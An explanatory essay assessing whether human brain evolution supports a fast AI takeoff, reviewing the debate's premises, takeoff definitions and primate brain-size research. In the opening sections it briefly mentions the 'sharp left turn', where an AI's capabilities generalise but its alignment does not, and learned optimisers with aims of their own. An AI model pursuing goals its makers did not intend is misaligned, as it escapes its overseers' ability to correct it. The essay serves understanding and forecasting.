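# Human evolution as evidence for fast AI takeoff

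## What the argument claims and the facts it starts from

For nearly all of their history, humans and their ancestors lived by gathering plants, hunting, making simple tools and managing their relations with one another. Humans have only recently begun to do algebra and trade bonds, and in 1969 they put two men on the Moon, all with brains much like those of people who lived before farming. Chimpanzees, which together with bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, have no comparable achievements. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see this history as a clue to how machines might develop. Evolution produced a very wide range of abilities from a short list of practical problems, and did so quickly by evolutionary standards. Engineers who train an AI system on limited tasks might likewise end up with something far more capable than the tasks required, and might get there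 suddenly.

The puzzle is the mismatch between what human brains evolved to do and what people now do with them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that people play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting tigers on the savanna, and program computers with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows.

Most of the debate over this history has taken place on blogs and forums and in technical reports. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress in late 2008, and Yudkowsky's report followed in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Arguments about fast takeoff* and a longer post, *Takeoff Speeds*, in 2018. Richard Ngo's *Continuing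 the takeoffs debate* and Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* are both responses from 2020. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the subject in late 2021, and Scott Alexander summarised their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Nate Soares wrote in 2022 about a "sharp left turn", his name for a predicted point at which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise widely but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intended, does not. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* appeared in April 2023.

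### The dates

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 7 million years ago |
| Oldest known stone tools (Kenya) | 3.3 million years ago |
| Oldest known fossil of the genus *Homo* (Ethiopia) | 2.8 million years ago |
| Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* (Morocco) | 300,000 years ago |
| Farming begins | 9000 BC |
| Writing begins (Mesopotamia) | 3300 BC |

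The older dates change whenever someone finds an earlier specimen, and estimates of the split differ by a million years or more. Alexander's figure of seven million years is rounded. The date for farming comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts.

The table shows that the oldest tools are older than the oldest *Homo*, so toolmaking began among hominins (members of the human lineage after the split) whose brains were probably not much larger than a chimpanzee's. It also shows that *Homo sapiens* existed for about 96 per cent of its history before anyone farmed. People went from farming to landing on the Moon in about 11,000 years, less than a fifth of one per cent of the time since the split, and brains changed little in that period. There were therefore two rapid changes, one in bodies and brains over millions of years and one in technology over thousands. Anyone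 who cites "the human jump" as evidence ought to specify which one they mean.

### The five premises

Ngo gives the short version of the argument in two sentences: humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, very quickly by the standard of earlier progress, and so AI systems may at some point start improving very quickly as well. That version leaves most of the work unstated. In full, the argument needs something like this:

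1. Selection acted on narrow tasks, such as finding food, making tools and outwitting rivals.
2. The reasoning that resulted extends far beyond those tasks.
3. The change needed little evolutionary time and only modest changes to the brain.
4. Much of the gain lay in individual minds, as opposed to the knowledge that people share.
5. AI development resembles human evolution in the respects that matter.

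Natural selection, the process behind the first premise, makes an inherited trait more common when its bearers leave more offspring than others do. In a lawn mowed every week, for example, dandelions that flower close to the ground set seed while the tall ones are cut down, so after enough summers most of the dandelions are short. Selection pressure is the degree to which differences in a trait change how many offspring its bearers leave. Natural selection has no foresight, and before anyone had invented algebra, a talent for algebra could not, as such, have changed how many offspring a person left. In the premise, "narrow" means that the tasks of ancestral life did not include most of what people now use their minds for, not that ancestral life was simple.

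A domain-specific mechanism is an ability that suits one kind of problem. Face recognition, the usual example, lets a person pick out a cousin in a crowded station but doesn't help them sort receipts. Domain-general intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of problem, including kinds the species never met in its past. It lets the same person read the rules of an unfamiliar board game and play passably within an hour.

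Yudkowsky notes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He claims only that human intelligence is "significantly more generally applicable" than a chimpanzee's, and he thinks some people could never learn linear algebra. The second premise requires only this comparison. To refute it, a critic would have to show that what looks like broad reasoning is really a collection of special-purpose abilities that together happen to cover many tasks, not just that there are things human minds cannot do.

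"Little" and "modest" in the third premise are relative words, so the premise depends largely on what is being compared. Seven million years is about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian, the period in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils. Yudkowsky puts human brains at around four times the size of chimpanzees'. Fourfold growth is large for an organ that uses as much energy as the brain, and it is modest only when compared with the difference between cracking nuts and landing on the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks very little can be inferred from the size ratio, because most of the difference between the two species probably lies in how the brain processes information rather than in its size.

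The argument includes the fourth premise because the Moon landing is a poor measure of what one brain can do. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on it, using mathematics accumulated over centuries. Humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Yudkowsky points out that whatever part of the outcome is due to population size or writing cannot also be credited to better brains. If shared knowledge accounts for most of it, the fast biological change may have been a fairly small one that let people learn from each other, and the evidence for sudden leaps in the power of a single mind is correspondingly weaker.

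### Evolution and AI training as optimisation

The fifth premise carries the argument from animals to machines, and it depends on a likeness between two processes. Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, the weights. Developers train them mainly by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on some examples and scores its errors. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and by how much; this is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Each weight then moves a small step downhill:

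new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The program repeats this a great many times. Someone adjusting a shower does much the same with a single tap, turning it a little towards hot or cold depending on how wrong the temperature feels, and less as it gets closer to right.

Gradient descent and natural selection both improve something through many small changes against a measure of success, and neither needs a designer who understands the result. The result may itself be able to learn, so participants in the debate distinguish outer optimisation, the slow process that shapes a learner, from inner optimisation, the faster learning that the learner then does itself. Suppose a restaurant chain closes its unprofitable branches and copies its profitable ones each year, while a cook in each branch tastes the soup and adjusts the salt each day. Closing and copying branches is the outer process,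 which head office can carry out without knowing anything about soup, and the cook's tasting and adjusting is the inner one.

The terms come from Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which calls the outer process the "base optimizer" and a learned system that is itself an optimiser a "mesa-optimizer". Rice, Bensinger and Bloom's reference article *Mesa-Optimization* applies these terms to evolution, where natural selection optimises for reproductive fitness and has produced humans, who are optimisers with aims of their own. In AI, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the trained network to the human.

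The match is looser than the vocabulary makes it look. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well by an objective it represents internally. This is a stricter condition than being able to learn, and they leave open when a trained network will meet it. Pope rejects the correspondence altogether, arguing that what animals learn in their lifetimes is lost when each generation dies. Anyone who relies on the fifth premise therefore has to say which features of evolution carry over to AI, and the answer depends on the conclusion they want to reach.

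### Three conclusions

Writers who cite human evolution draw at least three different conclusions from it, often together. The first, breadth, is that an AI trained on narrow tasks may acquire wide abilities. The second, abruptness, is that AI capability may rise very steeply over a short period or after a small change in design. The third, acceleration, is that progress may keep getting faster because AI systems improve AI systems. Garfinkel distinguishes the last two as the "sudden emergence" of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as wide as a human's) and its "explosive aftermath".

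The claim about breadth depends on selection having been narrow and human reasoning being wide (premises 1 and 2), and on evolution being similar enough to training to be a guide to it (premise 5). It does not depend on the short timescale, because a change that took a billion years would still show that a process that rewards a few skills can produce many. It also depends little on how much of human ability comes from brains and how much from culture, since a mind must already be fairly versatile to learn what a culture teaches. The claim would fail if evidence showed that ancestral life was so varied that selection favoured flexibility directly. Humans' wide abilities would then have come from wide demands, and would not be an example of narrow training that generalised.

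The case for abruptness depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. The change must have been quick, and a good part of it must have happened inside individual heads, because otherwise the evidence is about the growth of societies. The new abilities must also be broad enough (premise 2) to count as a leap, and the likeness to AI must extend to the pace of improvement. The first premise, that selection was narrow, isn't needed for abruptness and even weakens the case for it. If selection never favoured science or technology, their sudden appearance might reflect a change in what it favoured rather than a steep step in the difficulty of building minds, which is the core of Christiano's objection. An advocate who uses the first premise to argue for breadth therefore has to explain why it doesn't undermine the case for abruptness.

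AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If scores on a test had been rising by two points a year and a single new method added twenty, the jump would equal ten years of progress. The group found none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, though it regards the question as open.

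Acceleration requires a further premise that evolution cannot supply, namely that an AI could turn its own ability into better AI faster than the remaining problems get harder. Advocates speak of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the further intelligence gained by applying existing intelligence to improving itself. Yudkowsky notes that humans benefited from agriculture, science and computing but could never use those benefits to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. The fossil record can bear on how hard each successive improvement was for natural selection to find (premise 3) and on whether the improvements were in minds at all (premise 4), but the acceleration premise is a separate question about AI research. Accepting acceleration also does not require accepting abruptness. Christiano, for example, expects runaway growth from AI that improves AI, but thinks that systems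 that are mediocre at the job will come before systems that are great at it.

### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the rise of AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a fast takeoff, this rise is too abrupt to include the years of visible, accelerating growth that come first in a slow takeoff. Even a slow takeoff may still be quick by any historical standard. Writers draw the line between the two in different places. According to Kokotajlo, Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom but could be slow for Christiano.

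Christiano proposed a measurable test, under which takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one means 100 per cent. A slow takeoff is therefore one in which the world spends time in the middle range before it reaches the extreme one. The two intervals must not overlap. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment.

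Kokotajlo applied a scaled version of the test to estimates of past world output. He looked for periods in which output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many, and found two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, apparently without having doubled before within 24,000 years, though he warns that the data for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not meet the test. By this measure, a fast takeoff would have precedents, but only ancient ones based on rough estimates.

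Christiano's test measures the economy, whereas the argument from evolution is about minds, and one can speed up without the other. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy in which AI drives only one part. To put numbers on it, suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. After two years total output is up by only about a tenth. In the third year it nearly doubles, and in the fourth it grows more than fivefold. Output does not double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

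## How selection for toolmaking, foraging and social rivalry could enlarge reasoning

If selection for narrow abilities produced broad reasoning, as the first two premises hold, some mechanism must connect the two. Most researchers have looked for it in brain size, partly because brain size, unlike reasoning, can be estimated from fossil skulls. Large brains also need explaining because they use so much energy. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) puts the brain's share of the human body's resting energy use at about 20 per cent in adults and about 66 per cent at its peak in childhood. Natural selection tends to eliminate anything that uses this much energy unless it helps its owner leave more offspring, so something in ancestral life presumably made large brains an advantage.

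Human brains are usually thought to have grown because bigger brains helped with making tools, finding food or outwitting rivals. To use any of these tasks in the argument from evolution, advocates have to show both that selection for the task favored a bigger brain and that a brain enlarged for it would be better at other things. Researchers have studied the first claim far more than the second.

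### Toolmaking

Knappers make stone tools by striking flakes off a lump of stone, the core, with a hammer of stone, bone or antler. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, describe knapping as a skill of predicting and controlling fracture. How the stone breaks depends on the force and location of the blow, the shape of the core at that spot and how the knapper holds it. A small error can ruin the core, since the knapper can't put a flake back. The swing is too quick to correct halfway, so the knapper has to work out the result before starting.

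The earliest well-documented style of knapping, the Oldowan, dates from about 2.6 million years ago. Each blow depends little on the one before, and a knapper who takes off a poor flake can turn the core round and try another side. Handaxes, which belong to the later Acheulean style, are harder to make because the knapper works both faces towards a finished shape, and each flake has to leave a surface from which the next will come away cleanly. To thin the middle of the axe, the knapper may first have to grind or chip the edge until it will bear a heavier blow. This preparation only makes the thinning possible, and the thinning is itself a step towards the finished axe. A plan with goals nested in this way is called hierarchical. The Acheulean style appeared about 1.7 million years ago, and its tools became considerably harder to make after about 700,000 years ago.

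This kind of planning is the part of knapping most likely to help with other problems, since recipes and proofs also have steps that make sense only in view of later ones. But it may not be the hardest part. Stout and colleagues trained people in knapping over 22 months, for an average of 167 hours each. The trainees came to understand much better what they should do, but their striking accuracy improved only a little. If accurate striking also limited ancient knappers, selection on toolmaking may have acted mainly on control of the hands, which helps little with abstract problems such as algebra.

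Brain scans give the planning side more support. In a study led by Erin Hecht, learning to knap altered adults' white matter, the long fibres that connect distant brain regions. One affected connection runs from the parietal cortex, which helps track the body and objects in space, to part of the right prefrontal cortex. This prefrontal area is the right-side counterpart of Broca's area, which matters for speech. In other scans, this area was active when people made the more complex Acheulean tools or watched someone else make them. Stout and Hecht point out that it belongs to the "multiple demand" system, a network that many neuroscientists believe supports fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. On this view, the network divides a task into subtasks and assembles them into a sequence, as making a handaxe requires.

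The overlap is suggestive, but a network that helps with many kinds of difficult task would be active during toolmaking whether or not toolmaking had anything to do with its evolution. The teaching method may also affect which brain regions are active. Shelby Putt and colleagues, in *The functional brain networks that underlie Early Stone Age tool manufacture* (2017), recorded brain activity while volunteers learned Oldowan and Acheulean techniques, some with spoken instruction and some without. Acheulean toolmaking drew on regions for working memory and the planning of actions, but the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area was active only in people who had received spoken instruction.

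All of these volunteers also had modern brains, and they had grown up with language and probably with schools. The network they used to make a handaxe may not have existed in the same form 1.7 million years ago. Comparison with other living primates helps a little. The fibre bundle that reaches the right prefrontal cortex in humans goes only as far as a neighbouring motor region in monkeys and extends weakly into the prefrontal cortex in chimpanzees, so something has changed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. However, some of the difference between species may come from a childhood spent handling tools, because training alone can alter these connections, even in adults.

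The timing also doesn't settle whether better tools favoured bigger brains or bigger brains made better tools possible. Stone tools came before brain expansion, but for a long time they were rare and showed no steady improvement. They became common only after about two million years ago, when brains and bodies were also growing, and later increases in brain size seem to coincide with the two Acheulean stages.

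### Social rivalry

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that the main problem an ape has to solve is dealing with other apes. Apes do well on laboratory puzzles, although finding food in the wild seemed to him to take little ingenuity. Group life seemed to take more, because an ape competes with the rest of its group for food, mates and rank but also needs some of them as allies. It therefore benefits from remembering who supports whom and foreseeing how each will react. The "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, named after a 1988 book edited by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, emphasizes manipulation: deceiving others, not being fooled by them, and forming coalitions against them. Byrne and Nadia Corp reported in 2004 that primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, deceive one another more often.

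Rivalry can also keep selection going in a way that most practical problems, such as cracking nuts, cannot. Nuts do not become harder to crack because chimpanzees get better at it. Among rivals, each gain in cunning makes the problem harder for everyone else, which biologists call an arms race. Suppose an ape that spots some fruit learns to look away until the others have gone, and then eats alone. If the trick is partly heritable and brings in more food, it will spread. Apes that can recognise feigned indifference then have an advantage, so that ability spreads too. To fool them, the next deceiver has to wander off and come back later.

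An arms race has a cost, which turns out to be important. If the fruit goes to the cleverer of two rivals, what matters is the difference between them:

advantage = own skill − rival's skill

When two rivals gain the same amount of skill, the gap between them doesn't change, but both now have a larger brain to feed. Rivalry can therefore keep brains growing for some time without making anyone better off. The growth has to stop when the extra tissue harms survival and reproduction more than an occasional win helps them.

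Rivalry seems a plausible source of flexible reasoning, since fixed responses soon fail against opponents who keep changing. Predicting a rival also requires using what it has seen and what it wants to work out what it would do if circumstances were different. Planning a route or a repair takes similar "what if" reasoning. But a brain might instead acquire a specialised talent for reading other minds that helps little with practical tasks, much as many people who are good at office politics are bad at repairing bicycles.

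The best-known evidence for a social explanation comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992 he compared 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species) and found that those living in larger groups had a higher neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. He found no such correlation between the neocortex ratio and the amount of fruit in a species' diet. Dunbar used group size as a proxy for social complexity. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a group of 10 has 45 relationships to keep track of and a group of 50 has 1,225. Alex DeCasien, whose later work challenged the theory, recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* being convinced by Dunbar's results as an undergraduate.

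### Foraging

Leaves are nearly everywhere in a forest, but fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and may soon be gone. An animal that remembers where the fig trees are, and roughly when each will fruit, wastes less energy than one that searches at random. Some foods also take work to obtain, such as nuts that have to be cracked or roots that have to be dug up. On the ecological account of brain evolution, these tasks selected for memory, navigation and planning.

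DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested the foraging account against the social one using 144 species. That was more than three times as many as in previous studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). The researchers classed each species as eating mainly leaves, mainly fruit, both, or a diet that included animal protein. They then compared diet with group size, social system and mating system as predictors of brain size. They corrected for body size, because bigger animals generally have bigger brains, and for common ancestry. Ten closely related monkey species that eat leaves and have small brains may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. After these corrections, diet predicted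 brain size but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

TheScienceBreaker's summary of the study proposes that selection for the skills needed to hunt and cook may have come first in humans, and that the resulting changes in the brain provided a basis for complex social skills. An ability would then have spread from one kind of problem to another, which the argument from evolution depends on. But this is a conjecture about human history, and comparing diets across primates cannot test it.

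Grabowski and colleagues then found effects of both diet and social life. They objected that the usual statistical method assumes every species adapted instantly to its present circumstances, so it treats a monkey whose ancestors recently began eating leaves the same as one whose ancestors have eaten them for many millions of years. Their own method lets a species' brain size move gradually towards the size that suits its way of life. They had brain and body sizes for 183 species, and complete data on diet and social life for 128. In their best model, a strict leaf diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body mass left unexplained. Body mass explains around 80 per cent of the total variation, so these three factors explain only about 6 per cent of the total.

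They also read the dietary result differently. They think eating leaves probably made brains smaller, rather than fruit making them larger, because tough leaves take a lot of energy to digest and less remains for the brain. If so, the correlation shows which animals had enough energy for large brains but is little evidence of what those brains were for. Causation could also run the other way. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, list the possibility that brains grew for some other reason and then required richer food. In their subtitle, they describe inconsistent results as "the rule, not the exception" in this field.

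Later comparisons have not settled whether foraging or social life did more to enlarge primate brains. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet had the most consistent association with brain size, but also found some support for sociality. Total brain size may be too crude a measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* compares the whole brain with two regions that help control behaviour: the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard its food is to find, was associated with larger size in all three. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, was about as strongly associated as distance with the size of the frontal pole. Its association with whole-brain size was much weaker, and its association with the size of the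 dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was not statistically significant. Foraging and social life may therefore have enlarged different parts of the brain.

### A model of the brain's energy budget

Even a consistent correlation between group size and brain size across primates would not show why human brains grew. Large groups might favour large brains, but the causation might also run the other way, and the cause in monkeys may not have been the cause in humans. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the problem to explaining why a racing car looks as it does. Plotting engine size against weight for many cars would not explain this. The explanation requires a model, based on physics, of which combinations of parts work best.

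González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model of this kind. It follows females whose bodies consist of brain tissue, reproductive tissue and everything else. Each female has a limited amount of energy at every age, so growing one tissue leaves less for the others. Part of the brain's energy goes to learning and remembering skills, which help her obtain more energy. Growing a large brain early can therefore help her obtain more energy later, but it leaves less for the rest of her body and for reproduction in the meantime. Females inherit their growth schedules, and the researchers looked for the schedule that would leave the most offspring when everyone else also followed it. The model uses real measurements of the energy brain tissue needs, so it gives brain sizes in kilograms.

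Females obtain energy by meeting four types of challenge. The researchers varied the proportion of each type and looked for the mixture that produced adults with the brain and body size of *Homo sapiens*.

| Type of challenge | Example | Usual effect on brain size in the model | Share in the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | Larger | 60% |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | Smaller | 30% |
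| Competition between individuals | Outsmarting one rival | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly the returns to skill diminish | About 0% |
| Competition between groups | Two partners outsmarting another two | Smaller in most versions | 10% |

These figures are estimates of how often individuals face each type of challenge, so they don't show that ecology caused 60 per cent of human brain growth and cooperation 30 per cent. In the model, cooperation holds brain growth back, because someone with a clever partner can rely on the partner's skills and put less effort into acquiring her own. The best match for Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger, has 80 per cent ecological challenges and only 20 per cent cooperative ones.

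The model gives little support to an arms race as the cause of human brain size, because competition between individuals can produce larger brains only with bodies smaller than those of modern humans. As in the subtraction above, an improvement in skill brings in less energy when rivals improve as well, whereas the difficulty of digging up a root stays the same. If competition becomes fairly common, energy may become so hard to obtain from large-brained rivals that individuals do better by reproducing early than by growing large brains. Brain size then rises and falls in cycles, or collapses.

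This result counts against rivalry over food as the main cause of human brain size, but much less against rivalry in general, because the model includes only contests over energy among females and leaves out competition for mates. McElreath adds that some of the predicted sizes are sensitive to details such as how skill affects reproduction. The model also produces human-sized brains only if additional skill remains fairly useful as a person learns more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from a community's accumulated knowledge might have this effect, but their model does not include culture.

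### Brain growth as a by-product

The 2018 model gives only the end point of evolution. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) extended it to follow brain size over evolutionary time and found that human-sized brains can evolve without direct selection for brain size or skill.

In the model an individual's chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed, and her fertility depends on how many mature ovarian follicles she has (the structures that release eggs). Direct selection, meaning selection on a trait for its own immediate effect on survival or fertility, therefore acts only on follicles. Brain size changes because it is correlated with them:

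change in brain size = supply of mutations × sum over all ages of (genetic link between brain size and follicles at that age × selection for follicles at that age)

The "genetic link" is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. If the link is zero at every age, brain size does not evolve. In the simulation that leads to *Homo sapiens*, larger brains go with more follicles later in life. This link arises when food is hard to obtain and learning remains beneficial, presumably because a skilled adult has more energy for reproduction.

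A brain that evolves as a "by-product" in González-Forero's model can still be useful, because selection can favour it indirectly. Similarly, an orchard owner who pays pickers by the basket indirectly rewards those who own ladders, because they fill more baskets. When González-Forero counted indirect effects as well as direct ones, he found that selection favoured larger brains at the start of the simulation. The model has no direct selection for skill because he kept survival fixed and let only follicles affect fertility. A version in which clever individuals were better at escaping leopards would include it. González-Forero says that the model shows why human brain size could have evolved, but does not establish why it did.

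*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model's output with fossils. It reports that the model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, and that species with larger brains take longer to reach their adult brain size, as one would expect. The agreement on adult size is less impressive because the researchers adjusted the shares of the four challenges to best reproduce each species' adult brain and body size. These shares are fixed by three of the model's 26 adjustable quantities. Another 12 come from measurements.

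How brain size changes over time is a better test, because the researchers did not tune the model to match it, and the results are mixed. The *Homo sapiens* simulation matches the fossil record fairly well. The simulated Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier large-brained species, reach full brain size much too soon. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest members of the genus, swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 grams before stabilizing, which the researchers consider unlikely. They have not yet compared many versions of the model statistically, and they describe the by-product explanation as relatively uncertain.

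### From larger brains to broader reasoning

Even if one of these explanations of brain size is correct, it does not follow that the larger brain was better at reasoning in general. The comparative studies mostly explain differences in volume, and a brain can grow by improving a few special abilities. González-Forero's models represent skill at obtaining energy as a single quantity, and their equations do not link being good at finding roots to being good at anything else. González-Forero and Gardner put an adult's energy-getting skill at about 4 terabytes of information, and cite a rough estimate of 600 terabytes for the storage capacity of the human neocortex. Both numbers are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the skill in the model would fill less than one per cent of that capacity.

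González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think that brain expansion brought large gains in cognitive ability. Part of their evidence is that artificial neural networks perform better when they have more adjustable connections. That may be reasonable evidence for a biologist, but it is of little use to an AI forecaster, because it is circular to use AI to show that bigger brains reason better and then use human brains to predict what AI will do.

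Stout and Hecht discuss a hypothesis that, as primate brains expanded, the areas between the sensory and motor regions grew most and came under looser genetic control. These areas mature late and vary considerably from person to person, so experience has more influence on how they develop. Some evidence is consistent with this, since brain size and the pattern of the brain's folds are both strongly heritable in chimpanzees, whereas in humans size is much more heritable than the folds are. Reading is an example of what this flexibility allows. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain region for it, but people who learn to read reliably develop a patch of cortex on the left side that specialises in recognising script.

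If this hypothesis is right, it may not matter much whether tools, rivals or food made the brain larger. Any of them could have produced a brain that was more open to learning, with breadth as a side effect. This is probably the most promising way to get from the first premise to the second. However, cortical folding is only distantly related to reasoning, and the reading example depends on people having invented writing and taught it. Being able to learn many separate skills through teaching is also not quite the same as being able to solve problems that nobody has taught. To tell these abilities apart, researchers need to know whether individuals and species that are good at one kind of problem also tend to be good at unrelated ones, which measurements of brain size cannot show.

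## Whether human reasoning is general or a set of specialised abilities

The second premise of the argument requires human reasoning to extend far beyond the tasks of ancestral life, which a larger brain does not guarantee. Many evolutionary psychologists think that the mind consists mostly of domain-specific mechanisms, often called modules, and that it looks general only because it has so many of them. Psychologists who study intelligence tests tend to disagree, because people who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. The dispute matters for AI because a single general mechanism might be of little use until it was good enough and then help with everything at once, whereas a collection of specialised abilities would more naturally grow a piece at a time.

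### The case for specialised mechanisms

Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, distinguish "dedicated" intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational" intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A bat's sonar is an example of the dedicated kind. Cosmides and Tooby think humans have both, but that dedicated intelligence accounts for a very large part of what people think and do.

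Cosmides and Tooby argue for specialised abilities partly because a learner without built-in assumptions faces too many possibilities. Suppose berries differ in five ways, so that each is red or not, soft or not, and so on. There are then 2⁵ = 32 kinds of berry. A rule for eating them has to class each kind as safe or poisonous, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Even after testing 31 kinds, an animal would be left with two rules, one classing the last kind as safe and the other classing it as poisonous. It could make a sensible guess only if it had thought some rules likelier than others from the start. A sixth feature would square the number of rules. Cosmides and Tooby call this growth "combinatorial explosion".

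Real animals avoid it with what Cosmides and Tooby call "crib sheets", assumptions that evolution has built in. People who feel sick tend to blame something they ate recently, especially if it was unfamiliar. Babies of two and a half months already expect solid objects not to pass through each other. Each assumption helps with only some problems. Blaming a recent meal, for example, doesn't help anyone learn grammar. A mind that has to do many things well therefore needs many crib sheets.

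Cosmides and Tooby also argue that selection should produce solutions to particular, long-lasting problems, because an inherited trait spreads through a species only if it helps its bearers over many generations and across much of the area where they live. Venomous snakes were a danger for long enough to favour a readiness to fear them, but no single flood or famine lasted long enough to have a similar effect.

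The berry example shows that every learner needs assumptions, but not that they have to be narrow. The assumption that simple rules are likelier than complicated ones would eliminate most of the 4.3 billion rules, and it would also help with learning grammar. The better argument for narrow assumptions is that they are more accurate where they apply, and an animal that meets the same few problems all its life has little use for broader ones.

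The best-known experimental evidence for specialised reasoning comes from a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. They have to pick the cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is broken. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. They do much better with a rule that someone might cheat on, such as "if you take a biscuit, you must put a coin in the tin". Most people correctly check those who took a biscuit and those who didn't pay. The two puzzles have the same logical form, so the psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats.

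### How specialised parts could improvise

People also solve problems for which they cannot have inherited a specialised mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of !Kung San hunters in southern Africa, who tip their arrows with poison from the larvae of one local beetle.

Their explanation is that many specialised mechanisms work together, and each new one widens the range of problems the whole can handle. General rules of logic can be useful too, because the specialised mechanisms narrow down what the rules have to consider. A situation can also be new only in how it combines familiar elements. The hunter, for example, combines old ways of thinking about animals, poisons and things that fly through the air.

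Combining information in this way is risky, because facts that hold in one place may be false in another. Someone who learns that the mushrooms in one place are edible could die from eating similar ones three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose a "scope syntax", a set of mental labels that record where, when and for whom a piece of information holds. The labels also let people reason about things that have not happened. A parent who imagines a toddler reaching for a knife on the edge of the counter can move the knife, provided the imagined accident is not confused with memories of real ones.

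Cosmides and Tooby admit that probably nobody can yet fully explain improvisational intelligence, but their account suggests why it would extend beyond the tasks it evolved for. Improvising often means pursuing intermediate goals that have no value in themselves, such as collecting beetles that one does not intend to eat. A mind that can do this can also pursue goals that have nothing to do with survival, perhaps including proving a theorem. Two of the best-known critics of the general-purpose mind thus accept something close to the second premise. They disagree with its defenders mainly about what makes human reasoning broad.

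### General intelligence as an adaptation

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that selection favoured general abilities directly. Humans evolved in an unstable climate that could swing between glacial and warm conditions within decades. Inherited solutions to fixed problems would often have been out of date, so individuals who could work out new ones had an advantage.

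They accept that a general learner needs something to prevent combinatorial explosion, and propose that motives do this. A hungry child tries only things that might get it food, starting with those that worked before, and stops when it is full. Hunger sets the goal but not the method, so any ability that helps to reach the goal can evolve. Motives are only part of an answer, though, because past experience still has to narrow the options. A light that comes on when a safe opens would show a burglar when to stop, but would not reduce the number of combinations to try.

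Their main candidate for a general mechanism is working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, together with the control of attention. Both help a person keep track of several goals and resist distractions, whatever the goals are. People with frontal lobe damage can have trouble with this, and sometimes ignore instructions they have understood. In one study, such patients scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of unfamiliar problems than healthy people who matched them in acquired knowledge.

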